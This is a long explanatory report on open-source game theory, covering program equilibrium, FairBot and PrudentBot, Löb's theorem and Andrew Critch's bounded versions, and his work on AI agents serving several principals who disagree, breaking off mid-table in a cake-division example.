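# From programs that read each other's code to AI that serves many people: the work of Andrew Critch and other former MIRI researchers

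## The researchers and the game theory they started from

Open-source game theory is the study of games whose players are computer programs that can read each other's source code before they act. In 2014, researchers around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, published a proof that such programs can cooperate where ordinary players would betray each other. The mathematician Andrew Critch extended the result in 2016 while on MIRI's staff. He has since worked on AI systems that serve several owners who disagree, on many people delegating tasks to many AI systems, and on disasters that no single faulty system causes. This report examines which ideas passed from each piece of work to the next, which ones Critch and his co-authors had to build afresh, and why. This line of work is mainly Critch's, with different co-authors along the way, and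 it would be a stretch to call it a school.

### Utility, evidence and the Prisoner's Dilemma

Game theorists use numbers called utilities to represent how much a player values each outcome. When an option could lead to several outcomes, the player multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. The sum is the option's expected utility, and a rational player, in this narrow sense, picks the option with the highest expected utility.

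Suppose Alice has an old machine in her workshop. Replacing it is worth 2 to her, and keeping it is worth 3 if it is sound and 0 if it is faulty. If she thinks the chance of a fault is one half, keeping it has an expected utility of 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5, so she should replace it. She should keep it only if she is more than two-thirds sure that it is sound. Doubling all of Alice's numbers would not change her choice, so the size of a utility means nothing by itself, and nobody can tell from the numbers alone whether a 3 for Alice matters more than a 2 for somebody else.

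Bayes' rule determines how much probabilities should change with new evidence. Suppose a working machine jams on one day in ten and a faulty one on five days in ten, independently each day. Bob, who owns half the workshop and has the same utilities as Alice, starts out thinking there is only a 5 percent chance of a fault. Then the machine jams. A jam is five times as likely from a faulty machine, so Alice and Bob should each multiply their odds of a fault by five. Alice goes from 1:1 to 5:1, or 83 percent, and wants to replace the machine. Bob goes from 1:19 to 5:19, or about 21 percent, and wants to keep it. Neither has made a mistake. A second jam takes Bob to 25:19, or about 57 percent, and he now wants to replace it too.

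Alice also predicted the first jam better than Bob did. Beforehand, she gave a jam that day a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.30, while he gave it 0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.12. A 2017 theorem of Critch's about one agent that serves two such people depends on this difference.

Alice and Bob agree on what they want but have different beliefs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the players' interests conflict. Each of the two players either cooperates or defects, without knowing what the other will do. The payoffs below come from *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016), with player 1's utility first in each cell.

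| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting raises a player's own payoff by 1 and lowers the other player's by 2. Let *p* be player 1's probability that player 2 will cooperate. Then cooperating has an expected utility of 2*p*, and defecting has 3*p* + (1 − *p*) = 2*p* + 1. Defecting is better by 1 whatever *p* is, so evidence about player 2's likely move doesn't affect player 1's best choice.

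A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one per player, from which no player can gain by switching alone. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player could go from 2 to 3 by defecting. Nor is an outcome where only one player cooperates, because that player could go from 0 to 1 by defecting. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, since a player who switched alone would drop from 1 to 0. Critch notes that it is also the only correlated equilibrium, meaning that the players do no better if they can condition their moves on a shared signal. This analysis assumes that the payoffs in the table include everything that matters to the players. If defecting also damaged a player's reputation, the 3 would have to be smaller, which would change the game.

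An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no other available outcome is better for one player without being worse for another. Three of the four cells qualify, including the one where player 1 gets 3 and player 2 gets nothing, so Pareto optimality has little to do with fairness. It rules out waste, and the only wasteful outcome here is mutual defection, because mutual cooperation is better for both players. Mutual defection is also the game's only equilibrium, which is why the example has bothered people for so long.

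When people disagree about the facts, as Alice and Bob do, they will calculate different expected utilities for the same plan. We therefore calculate each person's expected utility from that person's own beliefs. A plan is then Pareto-optimal if no other plan raises one person's expected utility without lowering the other's.

### Why MIRI cared about programs that reason about programs

By MIRI's account, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded it in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, on the theory that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky decided that this theory was completely wrong, and around 2003 the organisation began working on how to make such AI safe. From about 2006 to 2012 it mostly tried to build communities focused on reducing extinction risk and reasoning better. In 2013 it made a research programme called Agent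 Foundations its main work.

In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) described the aims of that programme, which were to learn how to build an agent that reliably pursues the goals people give it, how to state goals worth pursuing, and how to make the agent help its programmers correct their mistakes. They thought that some of the theory had to come before the engineering. They compared the problem to computer chess, where nobody can search the full tree of possible games, but a programmer who has never heard of game trees will struggle to explain why a shortcut should work. MIRI was looking for the equivalent of the game tree for agents in general.

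The researchers came to the Prisoner's Dilemma through a puzzle about what "the best available action" means. In the puzzle, a deterministic program plays against an exact copy of itself. Standard causal reasoning treats the copy's move as fixed and so favors defection, for the reason above. But the two programs must make the same move, so they can only get 2 each by cooperating or 1 each by defecting. Soares and Fallenstein concluded that causal reasoning picks the wrong action here because it ignores a logical link between the players. They had no satisfactory replacement, but they wrote that a good theory would also need to cover an opponent running the same algorithm in another programming language and one that matches the player's move only 98 percent of the time.

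In the 98 percent case, if the player may count its own choice as evidence about the opponent's, cooperating is worth 0.98 × 2 = 1.96 and defecting is worth 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 3 = 1.04. A defender of causal reasoning will answer that the opponent's move does not depend on the player's choice, and that defecting is worth 1 more against either move. The two sides use the same payoffs but disagree about whether to hold the probability of the opponent's move fixed when comparing the player's options.

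In an older version of the argument, about people, Anatol Rapoport argued in the 1960s that two rational players who know each other to be rational should be able to cooperate. Douglas Hofstadter later called this line of thought "superrationality". Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) conceded in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, the paper with the cooperation proof, that it is controversial whether similar minds are enough for cooperation. They assumed instead that each player can read the other's code and try to prove what it will do, which is a stronger assumption but easier to state precisely.

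MIRI had another reason to study agents that reason about agents. A system that improves itself, or designs a smarter successor, has to judge whether the new system is trustworthy. It cannot predict every move the successor will make, because then the successor would not be smarter. It has to reason about the successor in general terms, which is surprisingly hard in formal logic, because a reasoner that concludes "this system reasons as I do, and my reasoning is sound, so its reasoning is sound" becomes inconsistent. Soares and Fallenstein called this the Löbian obstacle, after the logician Martin Löb, whose theorem is also the basis of the cooperation proofs.

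Critch made a more practical case for the subject, pointing out that there may be money in systems that can reason about themselves and others, for instance to negotiate. A Go player who realises mid-game that the opponent is stronger, and resigns to cut the loss, is already doing a version of this. Computer systems can easily read each other's source code, though this would be an extreme scenario for two humans. Critch compared his small games to those Thomas Schelling used at the RAND Corporation when he began to think about nuclear deterrence. The comparison is a reason to start with small games, but it doesn't show that large AI systems will behave like the programs in them. Patrick LaVictoire, one of the 2014 authors, didn't claim that for his own paper either. In an interview for MIRI's *Robust Cooperation* (2014), he described the paper's setting as a "toy universe" for studying decision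 theory, and its result as at least a philosophical hint that good communication can make cooperation possible without the usual costs of enforcement.

By the time Critch left, MIRI's decision theory researchers were using probability in settings where they had used provability, the basis of the 2014 paper. According to MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), senior staff now expected human-level AI sooner than before, and much of the new research would stay private at least until late that year.

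### The authors of the 2014 paper

Mihály Bárász, Paul Christiano, Benja Fallenstein, Marcello Herreshoff, LaVictoire and Yudkowsky wrote the paper. Only Yudkowsky was on MIRI's staff when it came out. LaVictoire, then a mathematics postdoc in Madison, had been trying to formalise one of Yudkowsky's decision theories. On a visit to the San Francisco Bay Area in July 2012, he sought out Yudkowsky, Christiano (a computer science graduate student at Berkeley) and several others to discuss it. The next month Vladimir Slepnev, a Google engineer in Zurich, showed him that the construction had a fatal flaw, which LaVictoire repaired in September.

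The work came together at a MIRI workshop in April 2013. Bárász and Herreshoff, both Google engineers, wrote a program to check how agents of this kind would play against one another, and Christiano devised the paper's main agent. Fallenstein, a graduate student at Bristol, found a gap in the argument that December and fixed it. LaVictoire put the paper online in January 2014. Slepnev did not coauthor it, but Bárász and colleagues credit him with the first proof that two programs of the simplest kind they study will cooperate.

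Most of the six then became more involved with MIRI for a time. Fallenstein joined the staff in March 2014 after attending four workshops, according to MIRI (2014). LaVictoire followed in March 2015 and had left by July 2017. Bárász accepted a post in 2015 but deferred it to the next year. Herreshoff arrived in April 2017 after five years at Google, according to MIRI (2017). Christiano had been a MIRI research associate as a student, and by February 2017 he was a researcher at OpenAI. In December 2024, MIRI's *Our Team* still listed Yudkowsky and Fallenstein but not the other four, though MIRI describes its list of researchers as incomplete.

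### Critch's route

Critch is not one of the six. He finished a doctorate in mathematics at Berkeley in 2013, applying algebraic geometry to machine learning models. He also co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning and decision-making, and worked as an algorithmic stock trader in New York in 2014 and 2015. He joined MIRI on 1 September 2015, according to MIRI's *Final fundraiser day announcing our new team* (2015), and his 2016 paper lists MIRI as his affiliation.

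In 2017 he moved to the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which Stuart Russell founded at the University of California, Berkeley. He worked there full time until 2021. In May 2020 CHAI announced a long report on AI and human extinction by Critch and David Krueger, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, and called Critch the center's research scientist. Since the spring of 2022 he has been full-time chief executive of Encultured AI, a company he co-founded. Tech Policy Press describes it as a small video game company with a focus on AI, and it now does business as HealthcareAgents. An August 2026 copy of his own page still lists him at CHAI for about one day a week. He also advises the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropic fund, and designed the system it uses to turn several advisers' assessments into grants.

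Critch's reasons for changing subject are only partly on record. On his page, he writes that he works on extreme risks because many researchers are shy of discussing them, and that he might someday go back to thinking about benefits if the risks got enough attention. He does not say there why he left MIRI. The MIRI strategy post from that spring does not mention him, so any link between MIRI's change of priorities and his departure is a guess.

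In 2020 Critch explained more fully why he no longer put the alignment of a single system at the centre. In the Future of Life Institute's *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, an interview with Lucas Perry, he argued that companies will work hard on getting an AI system to do what its user wants, because they cannot make money otherwise. He thought work that is "both hard and not profitable" gets neglected, and his main example was getting AI systems from different makers, with different people behind them, to cooperate. He also objected to treating humanity as one agent with one set of values. Some people would accept a 1 percent chance of dying to double their lifespan and others would refuse, so they will not agree on which large risks a society should run. He still thought single-system alignment was a good place for researchers to learn, but he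 expected it to attract enough people anyway.

The interview dates from three years after the move, but Critch was interested in AI with many owners before either. MIRI's February 2017 newsletter listed a paper on an agent that serves principals with different beliefs, and *2018 AI Safety Literature Review and Charity* names Critch as the paper's author. He also kept working on open-source game theory after he changed employers. The résumé on his page lists it as a subject of his work at MIRI and again at CHAI, where it is followed by "joint-ownership protocols for AI systems" and "societal-scale risks".

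## How programs that read each other's code can cooperate

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player's payoff is 1 higher from defecting than from cooperating, whatever the other player does. In *Program Equilibrium*, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz (2004) kept those payoffs but had each player submit a computer program that reads the other's program and then chooses whether to cooperate or defect. His example was two programmers deciding whether to open some of their disk space to public use. He expected such situations to matter more as software agents, such as eBay's automatic bidders, acted for their owners.

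The two designers are now playing a larger game in which each one's move is to submit a program. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of that game, so neither designer can gain by submitting a different program if the other's stays the same.

### Cooperating with an exact copy

Tennenholtz's program compares the other program's text with its own, cooperates if the two are identical, and defects otherwise. When both designers submit it, both programs cooperate and each designer gets 2. If one designer submits anything else, the remaining copy defects, and the designer who switched gets at most 1. So the two copies form an equilibrium with mutual cooperation, in a game that people play only once.

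Each program only compares two files, without running the other program or predicting anything. Tennenholtz traced the idea to John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a list of instructions and a file that other programs can read. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, credits McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988 with finding the trick before Tennenholtz.

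But these programs cooperate only if their texts are identical. Critch (2016) pointed out that two such programs defect even if they differ only in a comment, which is a note for human readers that doesn't affect what the program does. Caspar Oesterheld, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, gave another example to Filan (2026), in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*. One designer writes "if the programs are the same, cooperate, otherwise defect", and the other writes "if the programs are different, defect, otherwise cooperate". Both designers had the same idea, but their programs defect and get 1 each.

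If the designers can talk first, they can agree on a text. Otherwise, they could use a looser comparison, but a program might pass it and still defect. Oesterheld recalled a tournament from around 2014 in which many programs checked whether the opponent's text contained particular words. The winner, as he remembers it, contained such words and defected anyway. A designer could instead list every text that deserves cooperation, but Barasz and colleagues objected that all the reasoning about whom to cooperate with would then happen outside the program, and they wanted a program that could do that reasoning itself.

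### Many equilibria and no way to choose

Text comparison can support much more than mutual cooperation. Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem, a result that describes every payoff the players can reach in equilibrium. The theorem depends on each player's threat point, which is the lowest payoff the others can hold the player to if the player responds as well as possible. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it is 1, because a player whose opponent defects can defect too.

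Under the theorem, a set of payoffs is possible in a program equilibrium exactly when the players could produce it by each picking a move, or a random mixture of moves, and nobody gets less than their threat point. To prove this, Tennenholtz has everyone submit the same program, which contains a planned move for each player and a punishment for each possible deviator. If one player's text differs from the rest, the other programs carry out the punishment against that player. The threat of punishment in later rounds has a similar effect in games played many times, but these programs can punish a deviator in a game played only once.

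A shared program can give the two players equal or unequal payoffs. Suppose it makes player 1 cooperate half the time and player 2 always cooperate. Player 1 gets 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.5, and player 2 gets 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1, the same as under mutual defection. A program with different text would give player 2 at most 1, so player 2 gains nothing by switching, and the plan is a program equilibrium. Its mirror image, the even split of 2 each, and mutual defection are also program equilibria.

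Requiring a Pareto-optimal outcome doesn't settle the choice, because the lopsided plan is Pareto-optimal too. The theorem gives the designers many equilibria but no rule for choosing one. They also have to choose before they write their programs, because each program's text contains the plan.

### FairBot and the puzzle of its twin

FairBot is a program that cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. Barasz and colleagues defined it using Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. PA can express claims about programs because any text can be turned into a number, so a claim about what a program does becomes a claim about numbers.

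FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, because it finds an easy proof that the program will cooperate. It finds no such proof for a program that always defects, so it defects. As long as PA proves only true things, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects, so its designer never gets 0. Barasz and colleagues call such a program unexploitable.

FairBot's behaviour against another FairBot is much harder to work out. Each searches for a proof about the other, whose behaviour depends on a search for a proof about the first. It would be consistent for both to find proofs and cooperate, or for both to find nothing and defect. If the programs ran each other instead, neither would finish, because each run would start another. Oesterheld fixes this by having the program sometimes cooperate without running the other.

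Two FairBots cooperate, but most people guess that they defect. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, informally polled about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty over several talks, using a version of FairBot with a limit on proof length. After about five minutes of discussion in small groups, around 95 percent wrongly predicted that the proof search would run out and the programs would defect.

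### Löb's theorem and the 2014 result

The solution depends on a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Write ⊢ *p* for "the proof system proves *p*", and □*p* for the sentence, written in the system's own language, that a proof of *p* exists. Löb's theorem is then:

If ⊢ □*p* → *p*, then ⊢ *p*.

In words, if the system proves "if *p* is provable, then *p*", it also proves *p*. So PA can prove "if *p* is provable, then *p*" only for statements that it can prove anyway. This is odd, because it seems that any sensible system should accept the implication for every *p*, and a mathematician who trusts PA does accept it. Critch illustrates this with the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved conjecture. If PA could prove "if the Riemann hypothesis is provable, then it is true", it could also prove the Riemann hypothesis, even though the implication seems far easier to prove.

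When *p* is a falsehood such as 0 = 1, the statement "if *p* is provable, then *p*" means that the system never proves 0 = 1, or that it is consistent. So a system that proves its own consistency also proves 0 = 1, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

For most statements, then, PA has no proof of "if *p* is provable, then *p*". Two FairBots are a special case, because their code makes a sentence of this form true. Let A be "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2" and let B be "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1". The 2014 proof, which builds on Slepnev's, goes like this:

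1. FairBot 2 cooperates if there is a proof of A, so PA proves □A → B. In the same way, PA proves □B → A.
2. A proof of "A and B" would give a proof of A and a proof of B. Each program would then have the proof it needs, and both would cooperate.
3. So PA proves □(A and B) → (A and B).
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B". Both searches succeed, and both programs cooperate.

The argument does not assume that the two programs have the same text. One FairBot could be in Lisp and the other in Python, and Barasz and colleagues showed that they could even search for proofs in different formal systems, given enough common ground between the systems. The same argument does not work for mutual defection, because FairBot defects unless it finds a proof of cooperation, so a proof of defection would not cause the defection it proves. Copies of a program that instead cooperates unless it finds a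 proof of defection will defect against each other.

Two FairBots are also in program equilibrium. A rival designer can get 3 only by defecting against a program that cooperates, and FairBot doesn't cooperate with defectors, so the designer can get at most 2.

### PrudentBot

FairBot cooperates even with a program that always cooperates, so its designer gets 2 instead of the 3 available by defecting. To fix this, Barasz and colleagues built PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it finds a proof that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot and a proof that the opponent defects against a program that always defects. A program that always cooperates fails the second condition, so PrudentBot defects against it. The table gives the payoff to the designer of the program in each row.

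| | Always cooperates | Always defects | Copy-matcher | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Copy-matcher** | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **PrudentBot** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

If PrudentBot worked only in PA, it could never confirm that FairBot passes the second test. FairBot defects against a program that always defects, because there is no proof in PA that this program cooperates. Proving that no such proof exists requires knowing that PA is consistent, since an inconsistent system proves everything, and PA cannot prove its own consistency. Barasz and colleagues therefore let PrudentBot run the second test in PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. PrudentBot then cooperates with FairBot and with itself.

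A program needs some test of this kind, involving a third program, to cooperate with FairBot and also defect against a program that always cooperates. If it checks only whether its opponent provably cooperates with it, it can't tell those two opponents apart. Barasz and colleagues proved this for the class of programs they study.

Barasz and colleagues used a deliberately silly example to argue that it isn't wrong to defect against an opponent that cooperates unconditionally. Someone with a cold can cooperate with the virus by going out and infecting other people, or defect by staying at home. The virus could defect by mutating into something dangerous, but it almost certainly won't. This is formally a Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent that always cooperates, yet nobody thinks the patient should cooperate in return. Somebody who did care about the virus would have different payoffs,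 so it would no longer be a Prisoner's Dilemma.

PrudentBot does at least as well as FairBot in every column of the table, but it isn't the best possible program. For any program, somebody can write an opponent that cooperates with everyone else and defects only against that program. Barasz and colleagues hoped to exclude such spiteful opponents by considering only those whose behaviour depends on what can be proved about their rivals. But that restriction still allows TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with defectors. They thought nobody should expect to meet a TrollBot in practice, but they had no formal definition of "best" that excluded it.

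### Putting a limit on the length of proofs

Critch noted in *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 3* that FairBot and PrudentBot, as defined so far, aren't technically programs, because no program can decide, for every statement, whether a proof of it exists. A real program has to stop searching for a proof at some point. Barasz and colleagues knew this, and wrote that logicians already had versions of Löb's theorem for limited proofs, so all their results would carry over with the right settings. Some readers were not convinced, according to MIRI's *New paper on bounded Löb and robust cooperation of bounded agents* (2016).

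In *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, Critch admitted that he had been among those who doubted that the limited versions would work. Several people had told him they expected them to, but he had never seen a satisfactory proof, and he knew that people sometimes don't write up a result because it is false. The existing results, by the logician Pavel Pudlák, didn't quite fit, because a FairBot that gives up after *k* characters has *k* in its code, so any statement about it mentions the limit on the proofs it is searching for. Critch wrote that most of his work went into getting around this.

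In his version, FairBot(*k*) searches for a proof of at most *k* characters that the opponent cooperates. Critch and colleagues note that even the trivial proof that an always-defecting program defects won't fit in 10 characters, but a billion characters, about 200,000 pages, should be plenty in any reasonable proof language.

The proof that two FairBot(*k*)s cooperate uses a sentence S that refers to itself: "If S has a proof of at most √*k* characters, then the two FairBot(*k*)s cooperate." The square root is a convenient limit much smaller than *k*. For example, if *k* is a trillion, √*k* is a million.

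1. Suppose that S has a proof of at most a million characters.
2. That proof can be extended to a proof that the programs cooperate. The extension needs a formal check that the short proof of S exists, plus a few linking lines that mention *k*. If the check is 100 times as long as the proof being checked, the total is a little over 100 million characters.
3. This is far less than a trillion, so both programs would find a proof of cooperation, and both would cooperate.
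4. So if S has a short proof, the programs cooperate. But that is exactly the claim that S makes, so S is true, and the first three steps, written out formally, are a proof of it.
5. The formal proof covers all large values of *k* at once, so it has a fixed length, apart from the few extra characters needed to write down a particular *k*. Once *k* is large enough, it fits within √*k* characters. So S does have a short proof, and the programs cooperate.

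The argument shows that FairBot(*k*) always cooperates with its copy when *k* is above some threshold. We can't tell from this argument alone whether a trillion is large enough, because that depends on how long the fixed part is.

The logarithm in Critch's theorem comes from the number of digits needed to write *k*, which grows with the logarithm of *k*. A number around a trillion, for example, takes 13 digits. In the general theorem, the programs may search up to some limit *f*(*k*) instead of *k*. Suppose that *f* grows fast enough and that the system proves, for every large *k*, that *p*(*k*) is true if *p*(*k*) has a proof of at most *f*(*k*) characters. Then the system proves *p*(*k*) for all *k* above some threshold.

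How fast *f* must grow depends on the length of the check in step 2. If the check is at most some fixed multiple of the length of the proof being checked, as Critch and colleagues assume, it is enough for *f* to grow faster than the logarithm of *k*. If the check is longer than that, *f* has to grow faster. FairBot(*k*) has *f*(*k*) = *k*, which leaves a very large margin.

A few months after the paper appeared, Patrick Stevens (2016) objected in *Parametric Bounded Version of Löb's Theorem* that the threshold might be infinitely large, in which case no real program would ever reach it. The axioms of PA describe the ordinary whole numbers, but they also fit number systems that contain extra, infinitely large "numbers", and no set of axioms of this kind can exclude them. The objection seems misplaced, because the threshold in the theorem is an ordinary whole number. The mathematician fixes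 it outside the formal system by adding up finite lengths like those in the five steps.

The 2014 claim that everything carries over to limited versions of the programs is still in some doubt. Critch and colleagues wrote in 2022 that they didn't know whether existing results in logic are enough for all of the 2014 programs, though they thought the question very promising. PrudentBot is a harder case than FairBot because it searches in two proof systems and has to establish that the opponent's search fails in a certain case.

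### Programs that are fair in the same sense

Two copies with the same limit are still a narrow case. Critch wanted cooperation between programs that different people had written, with different limits and without agreeing on the code.

When the two programs have different limits, the length of the numbers matters again. If FairBot(*m*) has a limit of a thousand characters and meets FairBot(*n*), where *n* has ten thousand digits, FairBot(*m*) cannot even write out its opponent's code within its limit, let alone a proof about it. Critch therefore gave the programs an extra allowance *G*, which grows with the length of the opponent's code.

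A program with limit *k* is "G-fair" if it provably cooperates whenever there is a proof, at most *k* + *G*(length of the opponent's text) characters long, that the opponent cooperates with it. The theorem is that any two G-fair programs cooperate with each other, provided that *G* grows fast enough and both programs' limits exceed some threshold. The programs' limits and the rest of their texts may differ. *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem, and a Robust Cooperation Criterion* (Critch, 2019), the journal version, presents this theorem alongside the generalisation of Löb's.

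A G-fair program must cooperate when there is a suitable proof, but it may do anything when there isn't. A program that always cooperates is therefore G-fair, even though other programs can exploit it. FairBot is G-fair (with the extra allowance) and can't be exploited. PrudentBot isn't G-fair, because it defects against some programs that provably cooperate with it, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

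Oesterheld's results are some independent evidence that programs with different designs can cooperate in this way. He took four programs from different papers: FairBot, PrudentBot, a variant of FairBot that looks for a proof that its own cooperation implies the opponent's, and a program that usually runs the opponent's code and makes the same move. With suitable settings, every pair cooperates, whereas the copy-matcher cooperates with none of them. His proofs ignore the limits on proof length, so they don't replace Critch's theorem, but they show that the designers needn't have chosen the same approach.

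In 2023 Critch published a simpler argument for groups in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, using a lemma by James Payor. Each member cooperates if it finds a proof that "if the group's cooperation is provable, then the group cooperates". *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* paraphrases the quoted statement as "the group is trustworthy". To see why everybody cooperates, suppose that the group's cooperation is provable. Then the quoted statement is provable too, because its conclusion is. Each member finds the proof and cooperates. This proves the quoted statement. The proof doesn't depend on the group's cooperation actually being provable, so each member finds a proof and everybody cooperates.

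The argument takes about 6 lines of logic, compared with about 18 for the proof that uses Löb's theorem, and it needs no separate self-referring sentence like S. It also sets no limit on proof length, so it does not by itself show that a real program would find the proof.

### What the result needs, and what it leaves out

A proof about a program's published code applies to the program that runs only if the two are the same. If a company publishes FairBot's code but secretly runs a program that always defects, every proof about the published code is correct, and a partner that cooperates because of them still gets 0. Barasz and colleagues called the perfectly reliable exchange of code the most artificial part of their setup. Asked whether rational agents will in fact cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, they answered "no, not yet". Oesterheld is more hopeful about the setup. He told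 Filan that program games could be quite a literal model of some dealings between AI systems, for instance if a charity published the source code of the system that decides its donations. Outsiders would still need some way to confirm that the published code is what runs.

The proof system also has to be sound. FairBot is unexploitable only because a proof that the opponent will cooperate guarantees that it does. An inconsistent system can prove anything, so FairBot would cooperate with a program that always defects.

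The search for a proof is also slow. The simplest version of FairBot goes through every possible string of characters in alphabetical order and checks whether each is a valid proof. With 100 different characters there are 10²⁰ strings of length 10. A computer that checked a billion a second would need more than 3,000 years to get through them, and the proofs that matter are much longer.

Critch and colleagues reply that the theorem doesn't depend on the order of the search. If both programs try the right proof first, they finish in a fraction of a second. But somebody has to know which proof that is, and a proof written for one kind of opponent may not cover another, so the faster programs lose some flexibility. In 2022 Critch and colleagues listed as an open problem whether two FairBots with a cleverer search could run and cooperate on an ordinary computer, and conjectured that they could.

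It is also unclear how far these results extend beyond formal proofs. Critch suspects that the same self-confirming reasoning could appear in neural networks that reason abstractly, but he concedes that this claim is hard to make precise. FairBot is meant to be more robust than the copy-matcher, but robustness has no standard definition. Oesterheld said a game theorist at his conference poster found this strange. Researchers have proved theorems about particular programs, and many share the sense that some equilibria are less fragile than others.

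Even a perfect FairBot would not choose among the equilibria in Tennenholtz's theorem. This is easy to miss in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the payoffs are symmetric and there is only one way to cooperate. Suppose two programs, each a kind of FairBot, must divide a prize of 10 and get nothing unless they agree. The first accepts 6 for itself and 4 for the other if it can prove that the other accepts the same split. The second follows the same rule with the shares reversed. Neither finds a proof, so both get nothing. Barasz and colleagues acknowledged that programs like theirs turn other games into bargaining problems without helping to solve them. They thought three programs dividing a prize by majority vote would be harder still.

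Critch's case for studying such programs early, which compares them with Schelling's small games, still holds despite these gaps. The poll of computer scientists gives it some support, since it is better to discover that trained people's intuitions are wrong in a game with two moves than in a negotiation between deployed systems. The poll also led Critch and colleagues to propose studying what such programs do before asking which ones people would submit. Program equilibrium assumes that designers choose their programs well, but designers cannot do that if they cannot predict what two short programs will do to each other.

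## How one agent should serve principals who disagree about the facts

Each program in an open-source game acts for one designer. In January 2017, while still at MIRI, Critch published a theorem about a single agent that acts for several people, companies or states, called its principals. Critch (2017), *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, gives the examples of two nations thinking of building a powerful AI system together and a couple buying a household robot. Before the agent starts, its principals choose its policy, a rule for what it will do in every situation it might meet. They therefore have to agree on how much it should favour each of them when their wishes conflict, much as the two programs that failed to divide a prize of 10 needed to agree on a split.

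The economist John Harsanyi's answer for principals who agree about the facts was to add up their utilities with fixed weights. Critch's theorem covers principals who disagree about them, and its weights change as the agent makes observations.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, considered how a group should rank lotteries, which are options whose outcomes depend on chance. He assumed that each member ranks lotteries by expected utility and that the group does too. He also assumed a Pareto condition, that the group finds two lotteries equally good whenever every member does. It follows that the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities, with fixed weights. In a footnote he suggested adding a stronger condition, that the group finds one lottery better than another whenever every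 member finds it at least as good and someone finds it better.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, derive the weighted sum with fruit, using both conditions. Ann likes apples, Bob likes strawberries, and both like coconuts least. Compare two tosses of a fair coin:

- Heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, and tails gives them both coconuts.
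- Heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry.

In both tosses Ann has an even chance of an apple or a coconut, so she is indifferent between them. Bob is indifferent for the same reason, so the group must be too. If we set the group's utility for two coconuts at 0, this indifference means that its utility for pleasing both people is the sum of its utilities for pleasing Ann alone and for pleasing Bob alone. When only Ann's fruit is at stake, the group must rank lotteries as she does, so its utility is hers multiplied by some constant, which is her weight.

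The weights depend on which version of the Pareto condition is used. Pivato distinguishes the versions in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*. If the group only has to be indifferent whenever all its members are, a person's weight could be negative, and the group would count that person's gain as a loss. Harsanyi's stronger condition makes every weight positive, but it doesn't determine how large each weight should be. The scale of a person's utility is arbitrary, and multiplying Ann's utilities by ten has the same effect as multiplying her weight by ten.

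The derivation assumes that Ann and Bob agree about the coin. Suppose Ann thinks it lands heads 90 percent of the time, while Bob thinks 10 percent. Ann is still indifferent, because she gets her apple on heads in both tosses. Bob gets his strawberry on heads in one toss and on tails in the other, so he now has a strong preference, and the argument fails. Critch told Filan (2020) in an interview that Harsanyi's theorem doesn't state this assumption explicitly. It implicitly assumes that everybody has access to the facts.

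### A bet about a cake

*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives an example in which Alice and Bob own a robot that is about to see a cake. The robot can give each of them half of the cake or give all of it to one of them. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none, and neither cares about its colour. The cake must be either red or green. Alice is 90 percent sure that it is red, and Bob is 90 percent sure that it is green. Each knows the other's utilities and beliefs.

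An even split gives each of them 20. The robot could instead give the whole cake to Alice if the cake is red and to Bob if it is green. Going by her own beliefs, Alice expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27 from this plan, and Bob expects 27 going by his, so both prefer it to the split. The plan is a bet on the colour. An outsider who thought the colours equally likely would expect it to give each of them only 15, so Alice and Bob both prefer it only because they disagree about the colour.

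The robot has three options for each colour, so it has nine plans if it doesn't randomise. Each cell below gives Alice's expected utility, then Bob's, each calculated from that person's own beliefs.

| | If green, all to Alice | If green, split | If green, all to Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| **If red, all to Alice** | 30, 0 | 29, 18 | 27, 27 |
| **If red, split** | 21, 2 | 20, 20 | 18, 29 |
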